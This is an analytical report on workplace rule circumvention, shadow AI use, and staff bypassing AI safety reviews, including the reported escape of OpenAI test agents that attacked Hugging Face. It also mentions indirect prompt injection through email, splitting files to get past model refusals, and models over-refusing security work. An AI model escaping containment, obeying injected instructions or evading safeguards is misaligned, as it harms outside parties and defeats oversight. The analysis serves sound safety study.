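
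An employer could help researchers learn what predicts circumvention by giving staff a questionnaire that uses code numbers instead of names and letting an outside researcher match the codes to system records. Staff would need to trust the researcher not to identify them, since otherwise those who break the rules most often would have the most reason to lie. The records would still miss some violations, such as the use of borrowed logins.

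### Ignorance, carelessness and weak enforcement

Many people blame rule-breaking mainly on the person who breaks the rule. Ophoff and Renaud asked 40 members of the public to rank 26 explanations from the research literature by how much they agreed with them, then grouped participants with similar rankings. One group of nine emphasised dishonesty and habit, and rejected the idea that rules were too difficult to follow. A group of six blamed habit and a lack of knowledge, and strongly disagreed that security got in the way of people's jobs. Only a group of three thought that people knew enough but looked for workarounds when the rules became too much. One of them admitted to emailing work to a personal address because the employer's restrictions made working from home slow.

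Ophoff and Renaud meant only to explore how people think about security violations, and forty people's opinions can't establish what causes them. All three groups agreed to some extent that people comply up to a point and then stop. Even those who blamed individuals seem to have accepted something like a compliance budget.

There is better evidence that ignorance matters, such as the study in which most employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so. Surveys of intentions are almost useless for testing this explanation because their designs tend to rule out ignorance. Each of Siponen and Vance's scenarios states the company's policy, so every participant knew the rule before saying whether they would break it. The low correlation for the excuse of being unsure of the policy therefore doesn't show that such uncertainty is rare at work.

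This method also has difficulty detecting carelessness, because it asks about intentions and people don't intend to forget. When Siponen and Vance asked security specialists in Finland for the most common and significant violations, failing to lock or log out of a computer came first, with 24 mentions from 54 respondents. Some of those users, like Seija, left their computers unlocked on purpose, while others forgot. An automatic lock would help those who forget, but might encourage the others to buy a device that moves the mouse to keep the computer from locking.

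Burden can also cause ignorance, because an employee who doesn't know a rule may have been too busy to learn it. *By revisiting security training through economics principles*, a post on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that employees make security decisions with limited time and knowledge. Employers often expect staff to complete training but leave them to find the time and justify it to their managers. For example, telling people to keep their software up to date assumes that they know which devices this applies to and what an update might break, and that they can stop work while it installs. The post recommends that the security team test updates first, tell staff what will change, and negotiate working time for installing them.

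Correlations between compliance and the likelihood of punishment give some support to weak enforcement as an explanation for circumvention. If the relationship is causal, checking more often would reduce violations somewhat. But enforcement explains differences within one workplace less well. Interns and nurses in the same hospital face similar punishments for using a colleague's login, yet interns were far more likely to have needed an account and not had one. Ignorance would explain the difference between the two groups only if interns knew much less about passwords than nurses do.

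On the whole, burden seems to explain deliberate violations, particularly sharing logins and skipping scans, better than ignorance or weak enforcement does. Ignorance probably explains more of the use of unapproved software, because an employee can start using a convenient website without seeing any sign that a rule exists. An employer can check which explanation applies by asking the people who broke a rule what it requires. If they can state it correctly, another reminder is unlikely to help.

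The measures in the table below come from different kinds of studies, so a correlation in one row can't be compared directly with an odds ratio or percentage in another.

| Predictor | Strength | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that getting a job done excuses a violation | Strong (.66), but the questions overlap | Siponen and Vance's survey of intentions |
| Working in the evening, when there may be fewer staff | Strong (odds of a workaround 3.6 times those in the morning) | Observation of Dutch nurses |
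| Lacking an account or permission | Probably strong (83% of interns had needed an account they didn't have, against 10% of nurses) | Staff's own accounts in hospitals and at the energy company |
| Colleagues' and managers' attitudes | Probably stronger than formal controls | *Validating a Control-Based Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, and interviews |
| Expecting punishment to be likely | Modest (.36 for violations that aren't malicious) | Trang and Brendel's meta-analysis, mostly of self-reports |
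| Expecting punishment to be severe | Weak (.24 for violations that aren't malicious) | Trang and Brendel's meta-analysis, mostly of self-reports |
| Not knowing the rule | Varies, and probably strongest for unapproved software | Self-reports, but surveys that state the rule can't measure it |
| Carelessness | Unknown | Mainly opinion, since surveys of intentions miss it |

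## Employees who use AI tools their employer has not approved

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. It is a form of shadow IT, but the tools are often free and need no installation, and a chatbot accepts almost any text. An employee can open one in her browser and paste in a contract without seeing any sign that her employer forbids this.

### What leaves the company

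Suppose a saleswoman pastes a customer's emailed complaint into a free chatbot and asks for a polite reply. The company that runs the chatbot receives the customer's name, the order and anything else in the email. It may store the text or use it to improve its models, depending on the terms of an account her employer has never seen. A copy usually stays in her chat history, and if the account is her own, she still has it after she changes jobs. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) quote an interviewee who worried that when employees paste in customer data, "you'll have customers sitting in your history".

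In an early example, Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). The uploads came before the ban and so did not violate it, though they may have broken older rules about confidential information.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 people, mostly senior managers, at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy and water services. Staff had put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into tools like ChatGPT. One organisation had a privacy breach when someone shared programming files containing personal information. Nobody reported a major incident, and several interviewees thought the risk was low because no customer data was involved. The absence of customer data is a poor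 measure of risk for a water company, since drawings of a treatment plant could help someone damage it.

An AI agent, which carries out tasks itself, adds to these risks because the employee no longer chooses each piece of information that leaves the company. If the saleswoman connects an agent to her work mailbox and shared files, it may read hundreds of messages to answer one complaint and send passages from them to an outside AI service. Canale and Soulis point out that agents act with the user's privileges, so this one could also delete a file or email the wrong customer.

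An outsider could exploit that access by emailing her instructions meant for the agent, such as an order to forward the price list. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the agent followed the instructions, the mail system would record the saleswoman as the sender. Agents can also write small programs and schedule them to run, and these may keep running after she has forgotten about them.

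It isn't clear how many employees have set up agents without permission. The Australian interviewees said they had seen only ordinary chatbot use. But IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 51 percent of employees surveyed by BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaks, had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. These accounts could both be right, because a tool that reads someone's calendar is connected to a work system but need not be an agent, and senior managers may not know what their staff have connected.

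### Data breaches and their cost

The most widely quoted figures on the harm come from an annual study of data breaches sponsored by IBM, which sells security products. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Shadow AI was involved in 43 percent of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). About half of these incidents ended in lost or compromised data, and about a fifth led to a regulatory fine. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that their average cost also rose.

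All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the study can't show how likely shadow AI is to lead to one. An incident that involved an unapproved tool may also have had another cause. The doubling is based on only two years of data, because IBM first examined shadow AI in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Some of the increase may come from companies checking for AI tools they would previously have missed.

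The 2025 report also gives a figure of $670,000, which Canale and Soulis describe as the average extra amount that organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid per breach. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* makes a much stronger claim, presenting it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI. Part of the $670,000 could reflect weak security in general. A company that has lost track of its staff's AI tools may also be slow to notice an intruder, and in the 2026 study, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost about a third more than shorter ones.

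The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that 68 percent of the breached organisations had no policies to oversee AI use or manage shadow AI. The study included only breached organisations, so it does not show whether those that avoided a breach were more likely to have such policies, which would suggest that the policies help.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how many employees use shadow AI range from about a fifth to two thirds, partly because researchers ask about different things. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT at a company with no AI policy is using an unapproved tool but isn't breaking a ban.

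Journal of Accountancy reports that 59 percent of respondents to a survey by Cybernews, a publication that covers online security, used unapproved AI tools, while only 10 percent of all respondents said their employer strictly prohibited them. At least 49 percent of respondents therefore used unapproved tools without believing that they faced a strict ban.

Other surveys asked about breaking rules. PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT problems, found that two in three office workers had used AI tools they knew company policy didn't permit, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*. Neon Cyber, a browser security company, asked people whether they had knowingly broken an AI policy, according to IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway*. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, cited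 by Canale and Soulis, covered any use of AI that went against an employer's policies, which could include putting confidential data into an approved tool. The computer maker Lenovo counted AI use that the IT department didn't oversee, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

| Sponsor | Sample | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Using AI outside IT oversight | One fifth to one third |
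| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with over 500 staff | Using unapproved AI tools | 49% |
| Cybernews | Over 1,000 US employees | Using unapproved AI tools | 59% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 48,000 people worldwide (the result is for employees) | Using AI in ways that broke policy | 44% |
| Neon Cyber | 227 US knowledge workers who use AI | Knowingly breaking an AI policy | 48.3% |
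| PagerDuty | Office workers (TechRadar gives no number) | Using AI tools they knew were not permitted | Two thirds |

The wording of the questions can't explain all of the differences. PagerDuty asked about knowingly using a forbidden tool, which fewer people should admit to than using an unapproved one, yet its figure is the highest in the table. Its question asked whether people had ever done this, which would include someone who tried a chatbot once and stopped, but its respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI.

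Neon Cyber surveyed only people who used AI at work, which raises the percentage it found had broken an AI policy. In BlackFog's survey, 86 percent of employees used AI at least weekly. If that were true everywhere and nobody else had broken an AI policy, Neon Cyber's 48.3 percent of AI users would be about 42 percent of all employees. Neon Cyber had only 227 respondents, so its result could also be off by six or seven percentage points by chance.

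Employees may not know how to answer when asked whether they use unapproved AI tools. BlackFog found that 34 percent used free versions of tools their company had approved. An employee who uses a free personal account instead of the business version her company pays for could reasonably call the chatbot approved, although her employer has no control over the account. Others may not want to answer honestly, since 61 percent of employees in the Melbourne study had avoided revealing their use of AI.

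Most of the sponsors also sell products or advice that a worried employer might buy. It seems safe to conclude that shadow AI is common among office workers, but a ten-point difference between two of these surveys means very little.

### Do employees know the rules?

Neon Cyber's survey suggests that clearer policies alone would not be enough to stop employees from using unapproved AI. Sixty-three percent of its respondents said their company had a clear AI policy that they understood, and 48.3 percent of all respondents had knowingly broken an AI policy.

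The respondents who said they had a clear policy and those who knowingly broke a rule could be largely different people. If all of the 37 percent who did not say they had a clear policy had knowingly broken a rule, only about 11 percent of respondents would have both understood the policy and broken it. If everyone who broke a rule understood the policy, the overlap would be 48 percent. IT Brew doesn't report the actual figure. It would be more useful to know whether people with a clear policy broke it less often than people with a vague one.

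The question also left out anyone who broke a rule without realising it, and there may be many such people. In the Cybernews survey, 23 percent of employees said their company had no official policy on shadow AI, and another 16 percent didn't know whether it had one. A survey by the IT company TrustedTech found that about 14 percent of employees used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*.

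Managers at the Australian organisations mostly blamed breaches on a lack of awareness. One said that staff "were just asking questions". Some of the confusion arose because suppliers added AI features to approved software, sometimes without much notice, and curious employees tried them before anyone had assessed the risks. Employees can hardly know that such a feature is unapproved if their IT department doesn't know it exists.

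Unclear rules therefore probably explain much of the use of unapproved tools, but they can't explain why people knowingly break a ban. Nearly half of Neon Cyber's respondents said they would use a tool that wasn't approved yet, and 41.9 percent said they would copy work data into a personal tool "just this once". These respondents seem to know the rule but not want to wait for approval.

### Senior staff

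Senior employees seem to use unapproved AI more than their subordinates. TrustedTech found that 65 percent of decision-makers used it, compared with 31 percent of other staff. In the Cybernews survey, 93 percent of executives and senior managers used it, compared with 59 percent overall.

Fewer than 14 percent of TrustedTech's respondents never used AI at work, so junior staff avoiding AI altogether probably doesn't fully explain the difference between them and decision-makers. Decision-makers may also use AI more often, which would give them more chances to use an unapproved tool. About 78 percent of decision-makers felt confident using AI in their jobs, compared with 43 percent of other employees.

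Senior staff also seem more willing to take the risk. BlackFog found that 69 percent of presidents and top executives believed speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37 percent of administrative staff. Senior people may feel the benefit of speed more directly, or they may be used to deciding which risks the company should take. A director who chooses her department's software may not think she needs anyone's approval.

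Weak monitoring is a less convincing explanation, because decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey were more likely than other staff to think that their employer monitored AI use. They may expect the company to notice and do nothing, which would fit the State Department's leniency towards its most senior officials. Asking respondents what punishment they expect would help to test this.

Managers also influence their staff's use of AI. In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent of the employees who shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools said their direct managers knew about and supported their use of the tools. Several Australian interviewees said executives' enthusiasm for AI had encouraged staff to experiment before the rules were ready. Employees who hear their chief executive praise AI may not take much notice of the security department's warnings.

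Technical access, like rank, can give people freedom to ignore the rules. At some of the Australian organisations, IT administrators installed AI tools without seeking approval because their accounts let them install anything. Some of them presumably ranked well below the executives, but they could do more damage by connecting the wrong tool.

### When a ban takes away an aid

For some employees, a ban on AI removes something that makes their job possible or much easier. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision people who worked in software development, mostly in 2024. Many relied on a screen reader, which reads the contents of a screen aloud. A sighted programmer can spot a missing bracket by glancing at a page of code. One blind programmer said that finding such an error in 1,000 lines could take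 him a whole day, but ChatGPT could tell him that it was on line 998.

Others used AI to describe diagrams and screenshots that colleagues sent them. Before, they often had to ask a sighted colleague or write their own tool, sometimes outside working hours. Several disliked asking for help because they feared looking dependent, and one had lost contracts after telling clients he was blind.

Eight of the 39 interviewees worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Three interviewees described using it on a personal laptop to avoid being caught. One said that in a meeting he couldn't keep pressing buttons to find a chat message while everyone waited. In terms of the compliance budget, the ban burdened these visually impaired employees far more than their sighted colleagues, although the same written rule applied to everyone.

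A sample of eight is too small for five out of eight to be a reliable rate, and Cha et al. didn't interview sighted employees at the same companies. Some of those employees probably used AI secretly too, because it saved time. The participants also had mixed feelings about the tools. Chatbots sometimes invent things, and a blind user may be unable to check a chatbot's description of a diagram without asking the colleague she was trying not to bother.

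An approved tool helps only if the employee can use it. One participant's company had built its own version of ChatGPT for staff, but he didn't know what it did because it wouldn't work with his screen reader. A survey asking whether his employer provided an AI tool would count him as having one. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers check accessibility before buying or building AI tools, and allow exceptions to AI restrictions for people who need them. The exceptions would have to be easy to request. One participant gave a vague answer when their employer asked how staff used AI, fearing that the details would lead to new restrictions.

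Many employees have no approved AI tools, or have tools that don't fully meet their needs. In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 percent said the tools fully met their needs. In Lenovo's survey, 22 percent of the employees who used AI said their employer gave them no AI tools at all. BlackFog found that 63 percent of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

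Sixty percent of BlackFog's respondents also thought unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Some of them would presumably ignore an approved tool that was slightly slower. A lack of approved alternatives is probably the best explanation for why the blind programmers used AI tools secretly, but it probably only partly explains why other employees did.

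### Bans, warnings and approved tools

Only one of the 27 Australian organisations reported no shadow AI, which it credited to blocking unapproved tools early and thoroughly. At several others, employees had started using ChatGPT before there was a policy and carried on afterwards. This is some evidence that blocking works best before people form a habit. But the organisation would only have seen activity on its own computers and network, so it could have missed staff photographing a screen with their phones.

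Suppose 500 employees use a public chatbot on their work laptops. The company blocks it, and 200 of them stop using it while the other 300 switch to their phones. The company's logs would show a 100 percent drop in users, but the real drop would be 40 percent. The company could also no longer warn the remaining 300 when they uploaded something sensitive. Several of the Australian managers preferred monitoring for this reason.

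Mark St. John, co-founder of Neon Cyber, told IT Brew that blocking AI tools creates friction, which drives people to find alternatives. He may be right about the 300, but the 200 gave up instead, and his company sells a way to monitor what employees do in their browsers. Nearly a third of the employees in TrustedTech's survey said they would keep using AI despite a ban, even if they risked discipline, but a ban backed by punishment might change the behaviour of some of the others.

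According to TechRadar, 53 percent of workers in PagerDuty's survey had received informal guidance or feedback telling them to stop using unapproved AI, and 48 percent had faced formal consequences such as an official warning. These figures do not show whether the warnings worked, because PagerDuty did not ask what people did after receiving one. If 100 workers had used a forbidden chatbot, and 40 of the 48 who were disciplined never used it again, all 100 would still truthfully say that they had used one.

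Many of the Australian organisations tried to draw staff away from public chatbots by giving them an approved tool, most often Microsoft's Copilot. Some blocked the public tools only after the approved one was available. Managers thought this reduced the risk, but said that staff still used unapproved tools, particularly where the approved ones lacked a feature or were hard to get. The approved and public tools were sometimes more alike than employees believed. At one organisation, staff who said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude learned that they could turn on some of the same models inside Copilot.

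These are managers' impressions, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure how much staff used public chatbots before and after the approved tools arrived. Some of the organisations could probably measure this. One had software that monitored for sensitive data leaving its systems and raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. If the alerts fell sharply after staff got Copilot, and an anonymous survey showed no increase in the use of personal phones, that would be good evidence that the approved tool had replaced the public ones.

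AI agents would be harder to count. Canale and Soulis built a program that checks company computers for them every hour and shows the user a notice to acknowledge, without blocking anything. In a small test on one computer, it found all 12 artificial agents in most runs. But an agent that ran only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three, so a company using the program might underestimate occasional use.

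Unlike the free chatbot, an approved tool may let the employer read what people type. Help Net Security suggests that some senior staff avoid approved platforms because they don't want their names attached to their use of AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52 percent of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. A better chatbot won't attract these people if they think their manager will see their questions. The employer could promise to check the records only for leaks of sensitive data and to keep them out of performance reviews.

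## Staff who go around AI safety restrictions

An AI safety restriction is a rule or control meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as a required review, an approval prompt or a refusal built into a model. An employee who pastes a contract into a forbidden chatbot, by contrast, mainly endangers her employer's information. Developers go around an approval prompt when they approve an agent's commands without reading them. Cases involving reviews and refusals are harder to interpret, partly because several kinds of failure look alike from outside.

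Suppose an AI company allows a new model onto the internet during a test only after a safety reviewer has approved the test. The model could get online without approval in at least four ways:

- An engineer with a deadline starts the test before the reviewer has answered.
- Her director tells the team to skip the review this time.
- A technician makes a mistake in the network settings, so a model that should have been cut off has a connection.
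- The model finds a flaw in the network and gets out by itself.

Only the engineer has used a workaround. The director has waived the rule, which he may have the authority to do. His decision resembles a workaround if he made it to save time, particularly if the rule wasn't his to waive. The technician was trying to follow the rule. A model can get out by itself even if all staff follow every rule.

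Quicker reviews might stop the engineer from starting early, but they wouldn't prevent the technician's mistake. Microsoft made a similar mistake in 2023, although its error made the control too strict instead of too weak. According to GeekWire, the company was testing a system for controlling access to AI tools and accidentally turned it on for all employees, which briefly cut them off from ChatGPT.

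### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before its first release or its use in another product.

In 2022, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, according to a 2024 New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times he had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

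Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this and said that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

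Microsoft's confirmation contradicts its earlier denial about the model but doesn't show whether the board had approved the test. Kokotajlo's account on that point was second-hand. The New Yorker's evidence is stronger, and Microsoft likely skipped the review.

The people in India were using a public search engine and didn't know that they were trying out GPT-4. Microsoft could argue that a limited test is not a release, but that would better describe a trial among its own employees. One user complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that a chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, though it resembled what other people encountered when Microsoft released the new Bing a few months later.

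Whether the test was a workaround depends on who decided to run it without review. If a product team started it without telling senior managers, it would fit the definition. If senior managers ordered it, they waived the review. That would still be closer to breaking a rule than an ordinary exception is, because a board shared by two companies has little purpose if either can waive its reviews alone.

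One possible motive is a belief that companies learn more from the public than from the laboratory. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in February 2023 that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". He may well be right that products need public testing, but the board could have reviewed the model first.

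The lack of consequences may have mattered more than the test itself. Madhyamam quotes the researcher Jacob Hilton describing the incident as "kind of completely ignored". Employees at either company who heard about it could reasonably have concluded that the board's approval was optional.

### Security staff refused by AI models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security staff had to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events without yet knowing who the attacker was. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, which blocked their requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

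The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company, but the staff had tried the commercial models first, so the refusals seem to have caused the switch.

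The Hugging Face staff didn't break their employer's rules, as far as its account shows, and they didn't defeat a control, since the commercial models went on refusing. They replaced a restricted tool with an unrestricted one, and their employer published the fact. This is an alternative to circumvention, though it could easily become circumvention in another workplace. Consider a bank that approves only one commercial model. If the model refuses to analyse a suspicious file, a security analyst has several options:

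| What the analyst does | Has she used a workaround? |
|---|---|
| Asks her manager for an approved open-weight model | No |
| Downloads an open-weight model to her laptop without asking | Yes, because it is shadow AI and breaks the bank's rule |
| Splits the file into harmless-looking pieces so that the approved model will answer | Yes, because she has defeated the model's safety control |

The analyst who downloads a model breaks the bank's rule, not the AI company's restriction. The AI company would have no record of the download, and the bank might not notice it either.

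AI companies can't always loosen their restrictions when customers complain. Platformer reports that the Trump administration forced them to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of prominent security leaders warned, a month before the attack, that such intervention could weaken American defences. After the attack, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort, so the alliance's complaints about restricted models need the same caution as a security vendor's survey.

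Hugging Face itself took a more moderate view, saying that the episode was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to have a suitable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Following this advice would let staff switch models quickly and with their company's approval. But the commercial safeguards would no longer cover some of the most dangerous material that companies handle, and each company would have to control access to its own model.

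### Vetted access

An AI company can also check who is asking instead of refusing everyone. Anthropic exempts people who pass its Cyber Verification Program from some of its safeguards. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer gives an angry account of the programme. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they worked on. It found a simple mistake that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work.

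According to techtipsy, applicants for an exemption must wait several business days, provide an identity document, and give up any special arrangement that limits how long Anthropic keeps their data, and Anthropic may still reject them. This is a lot of effort for a one-line fix, but less of a burden for an engineer who needs the exemption every week. The post is one person's view and doesn't describe bypassing the safeguards, but it shows why someone might try to, or might leave a security flaw unfixed.

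A wait of several days is also useless to someone who applies during an attack. Security staff could apply in advance, as Hugging Face advised them to do with open-weight models, but a company that has never been attacked may not think of it. Break-glass access would give a verified company an answer immediately and keep a record for someone to review the next day. However, reviewing a record afterwards works best when the organisation can trace the user and limit the damage. A hospital can discipline a doctor who opens the wrong file, but an AI company can't retrieve working attack code it has given to a criminal with a forged passport.

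The engineer also objects that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection is strongest if those models are as capable as the restricted ones, because refusals then mostly burden honest users. If the restricted models are much better at finding flaws, refusals still deny criminals useful help. Hugging Face's experience shows only that an open-weight model was good enough to analyse an attack, which may be easier than carrying one out.

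### Release pressure and a missed alert at OpenAI

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

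If this account is accurate, the executives put the schedule ahead of a warning. They declined to add a control, which is different from breaking or waiving an existing one. Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages in which employees raised their concerns, so there is good evidence of the warning. It is harder to know whether the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI also had a more specific warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which describes the company's technical report on the incident. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use the message board and had seen agents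 reach the internet without permission.

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight is fair for a single alert, but weaker if the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen in May. If they didn't know, the failure was mainly in communication, and reminding on-call staff to be careful would not fix it.

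The on-call staff investigated the alert and made a decision that turned out badly. Pressure and misjudgement do not prove that they broke a rule. To show that, an investigator would need to find a rule in force on 27 June that required them to stop the evaluation, and evidence that they knew about it. A message from a manager telling them to keep going regardless would suggest that the manager had waived the rule.

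More seriously, some outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development. If so, continuing development would have violated the policy, whoever made the decision. But that depends on what the models could do and when OpenAI knew it. Such rules also take effect only once somebody decides that a model has reached the risk threshold, so a manager in a hurry can avoid them without breaking them by putting off the assessment.

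David Robinson, who helped draft that policy, has since left OpenAI and criticised the pace of its launches. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he thinks the company is not taking the care its systems require. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson is criticising how the company works as a whole, and a company can take too little care even if it follows all its written rules.

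### Similarities to other workplaces

AI companies share several of the conditions that lead people to use workarounds elsewhere. One is that following a restriction is an immediate burden, while the harm it prevents is rare. Suppose one in 500 unreviewed tests causes an incident. A team that runs 50 a year has about a 90% chance of having no incidents that year. After several quiet years, its members may regard the review as a formality, much as staff at a Russian nuclear site came to see nothing wrong with an open gate.

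Staff at AI companies also face deadlines similar to those of other office workers, and the OpenAI executives' reply to the two employees is direct evidence of one. Most office workers who borrowed a login had a customer or colleague waiting. Staff at an AI company may be holding up a product launch whose date senior people have announced.

AI companies' staff are often experts on the danger, but expertise offered little protection in other workplaces. Software developers who knew about incidents with AI agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Concern about safety doesn't guarantee caution either, as the nurses who skipped barcode scans showed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development. Their signatures show that they were worried, but people who worry about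 the industry's pace can still hurry their own tests. The on-call staff in June understood the alert well enough to trace its cause, but still let the evaluation run.

Managers' tolerance is the last similarity. The test in India is the clearest example, if the accounts of what followed are right. Korbak and two colleagues describe what can happen when tolerance ends. OpenAI dismissed them, although they say they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They write that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, employees can only guess what is allowed. Their letter gives one side of the dispute, which seems to be about their dealings with people outside the company rather than an AI safety restriction. Still, the energy company's recruits would have been in the same position if it had suddenly dismissed them for using logins their managers had told them to borrow.

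These similarities make it plausible that staff at AI companies sometimes go around safety reviews, but they don't show how often it happens. Surveys of developers and an experiment with more than 1,000 testers provide evidence about approval prompts, but there is only one reasonably well-documented case of a bypassed safety review, and it may have been a decision by managers.

### Limits of the comparison

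Findings from other workplaces may be a poor guide to how an AI company should respond to workarounds, even if they explain well why workarounds happen. Most advice based on the compliance budget assumes that an employer can weigh the burden of a rule against the losses it prevents. This works reasonably well when the employer bears most of those losses. With AI, more of the harm may fall on outsiders, such as the people in India who didn't know which model they were using, or Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests.

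In a hypothetical case, a safety review delays a launch and costs a company $50,000. It removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $10 million of damage, of which the company would have to pay $2 million.

| | Expected saving from the review | Cost of the review |
|---|---|---|
| For the company alone | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| For everyone affected | $100,000 | $50,000 |

A manager who looked only at the company's accounts would abolish the review and might sincerely describe the change as reducing pointless burden. Hospitals have a similar problem, because patients suffer from many of the errors that workarounds cause. But a nurse can see the patient and a hospital knows who its patients are, whereas an engineer may not know who would be hurt if a model escaped from a test.

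Some staff at AI companies may also be able to change the control itself, whereas a nurse who copies a wristband barcode leaves the scanning software as it was. For example, an engineer who maintains a monitoring system could raise its alert threshold so that her phone stops ringing at night. With fewer alerts, nobody has to ignore any, and the company's records show perfect compliance. The change may be justified, but the company needs a second person to approve such changes and a record of them that the engineer can't edit.

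Past experience is also less reassuring when the system changes every few months. The team in the earlier example had one incident per 500 unreviewed tests. If the next model is more capable and causes one incident per 50, the team's chance of a year without an incident falls from about 90 percent to 36 percent, even if the team works the same way as before. A gate left open for an hour at a nuclear site is usually harmless because a thief is unlikely to come in that hour, but an AI agent inside a test environment may be looking for a way out and can do so continuously.

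For these reasons, some restrictions have to hold even when they burden staff heavily. Robinson argues that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants and airports, which have several layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that an irreversible loss of control over AI would be far worse than a single meltdown. The argument for layers also applies to smaller accidents, though someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will want fewer such restrictions.

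Several layers of protection can still fail together, as they did at Y-12. Under pressure to meet a launch date, for example, managers could shorten the review and reduce the monitoring, and on-call staff could let a test continue.

A company that can't relax a restriction can still make it less burdensome. It could employ enough reviewers to answer requests within a day, or include the review in the launch schedule so that it doesn't cause a delay.

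### Measuring the burden of AI restrictions

Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, recommends that organisations monitor how often AI models refuse their security staff. It calls the work lost to refusals the "safety penalty". Counting refusals is a sensible start, but an average can hide a high refusal rate at the times when staff most need the model. Suppose a security team makes 2,000 requests in a month and a model refuses 40, or 2 percent. If the team made 60 of those requests on the night of an attack and the model refused 30 of them, the refusal rate that night was 50 percent.

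The refusal rate can also fall because staff stop asking and move to another model. A more useful record would include what the person was trying to do, how much time they lost to the refusal and what they did next. Someone would also need to judge whether each refusal was justified, since counting refusals alone would give a perfect score to a model that never refuses.

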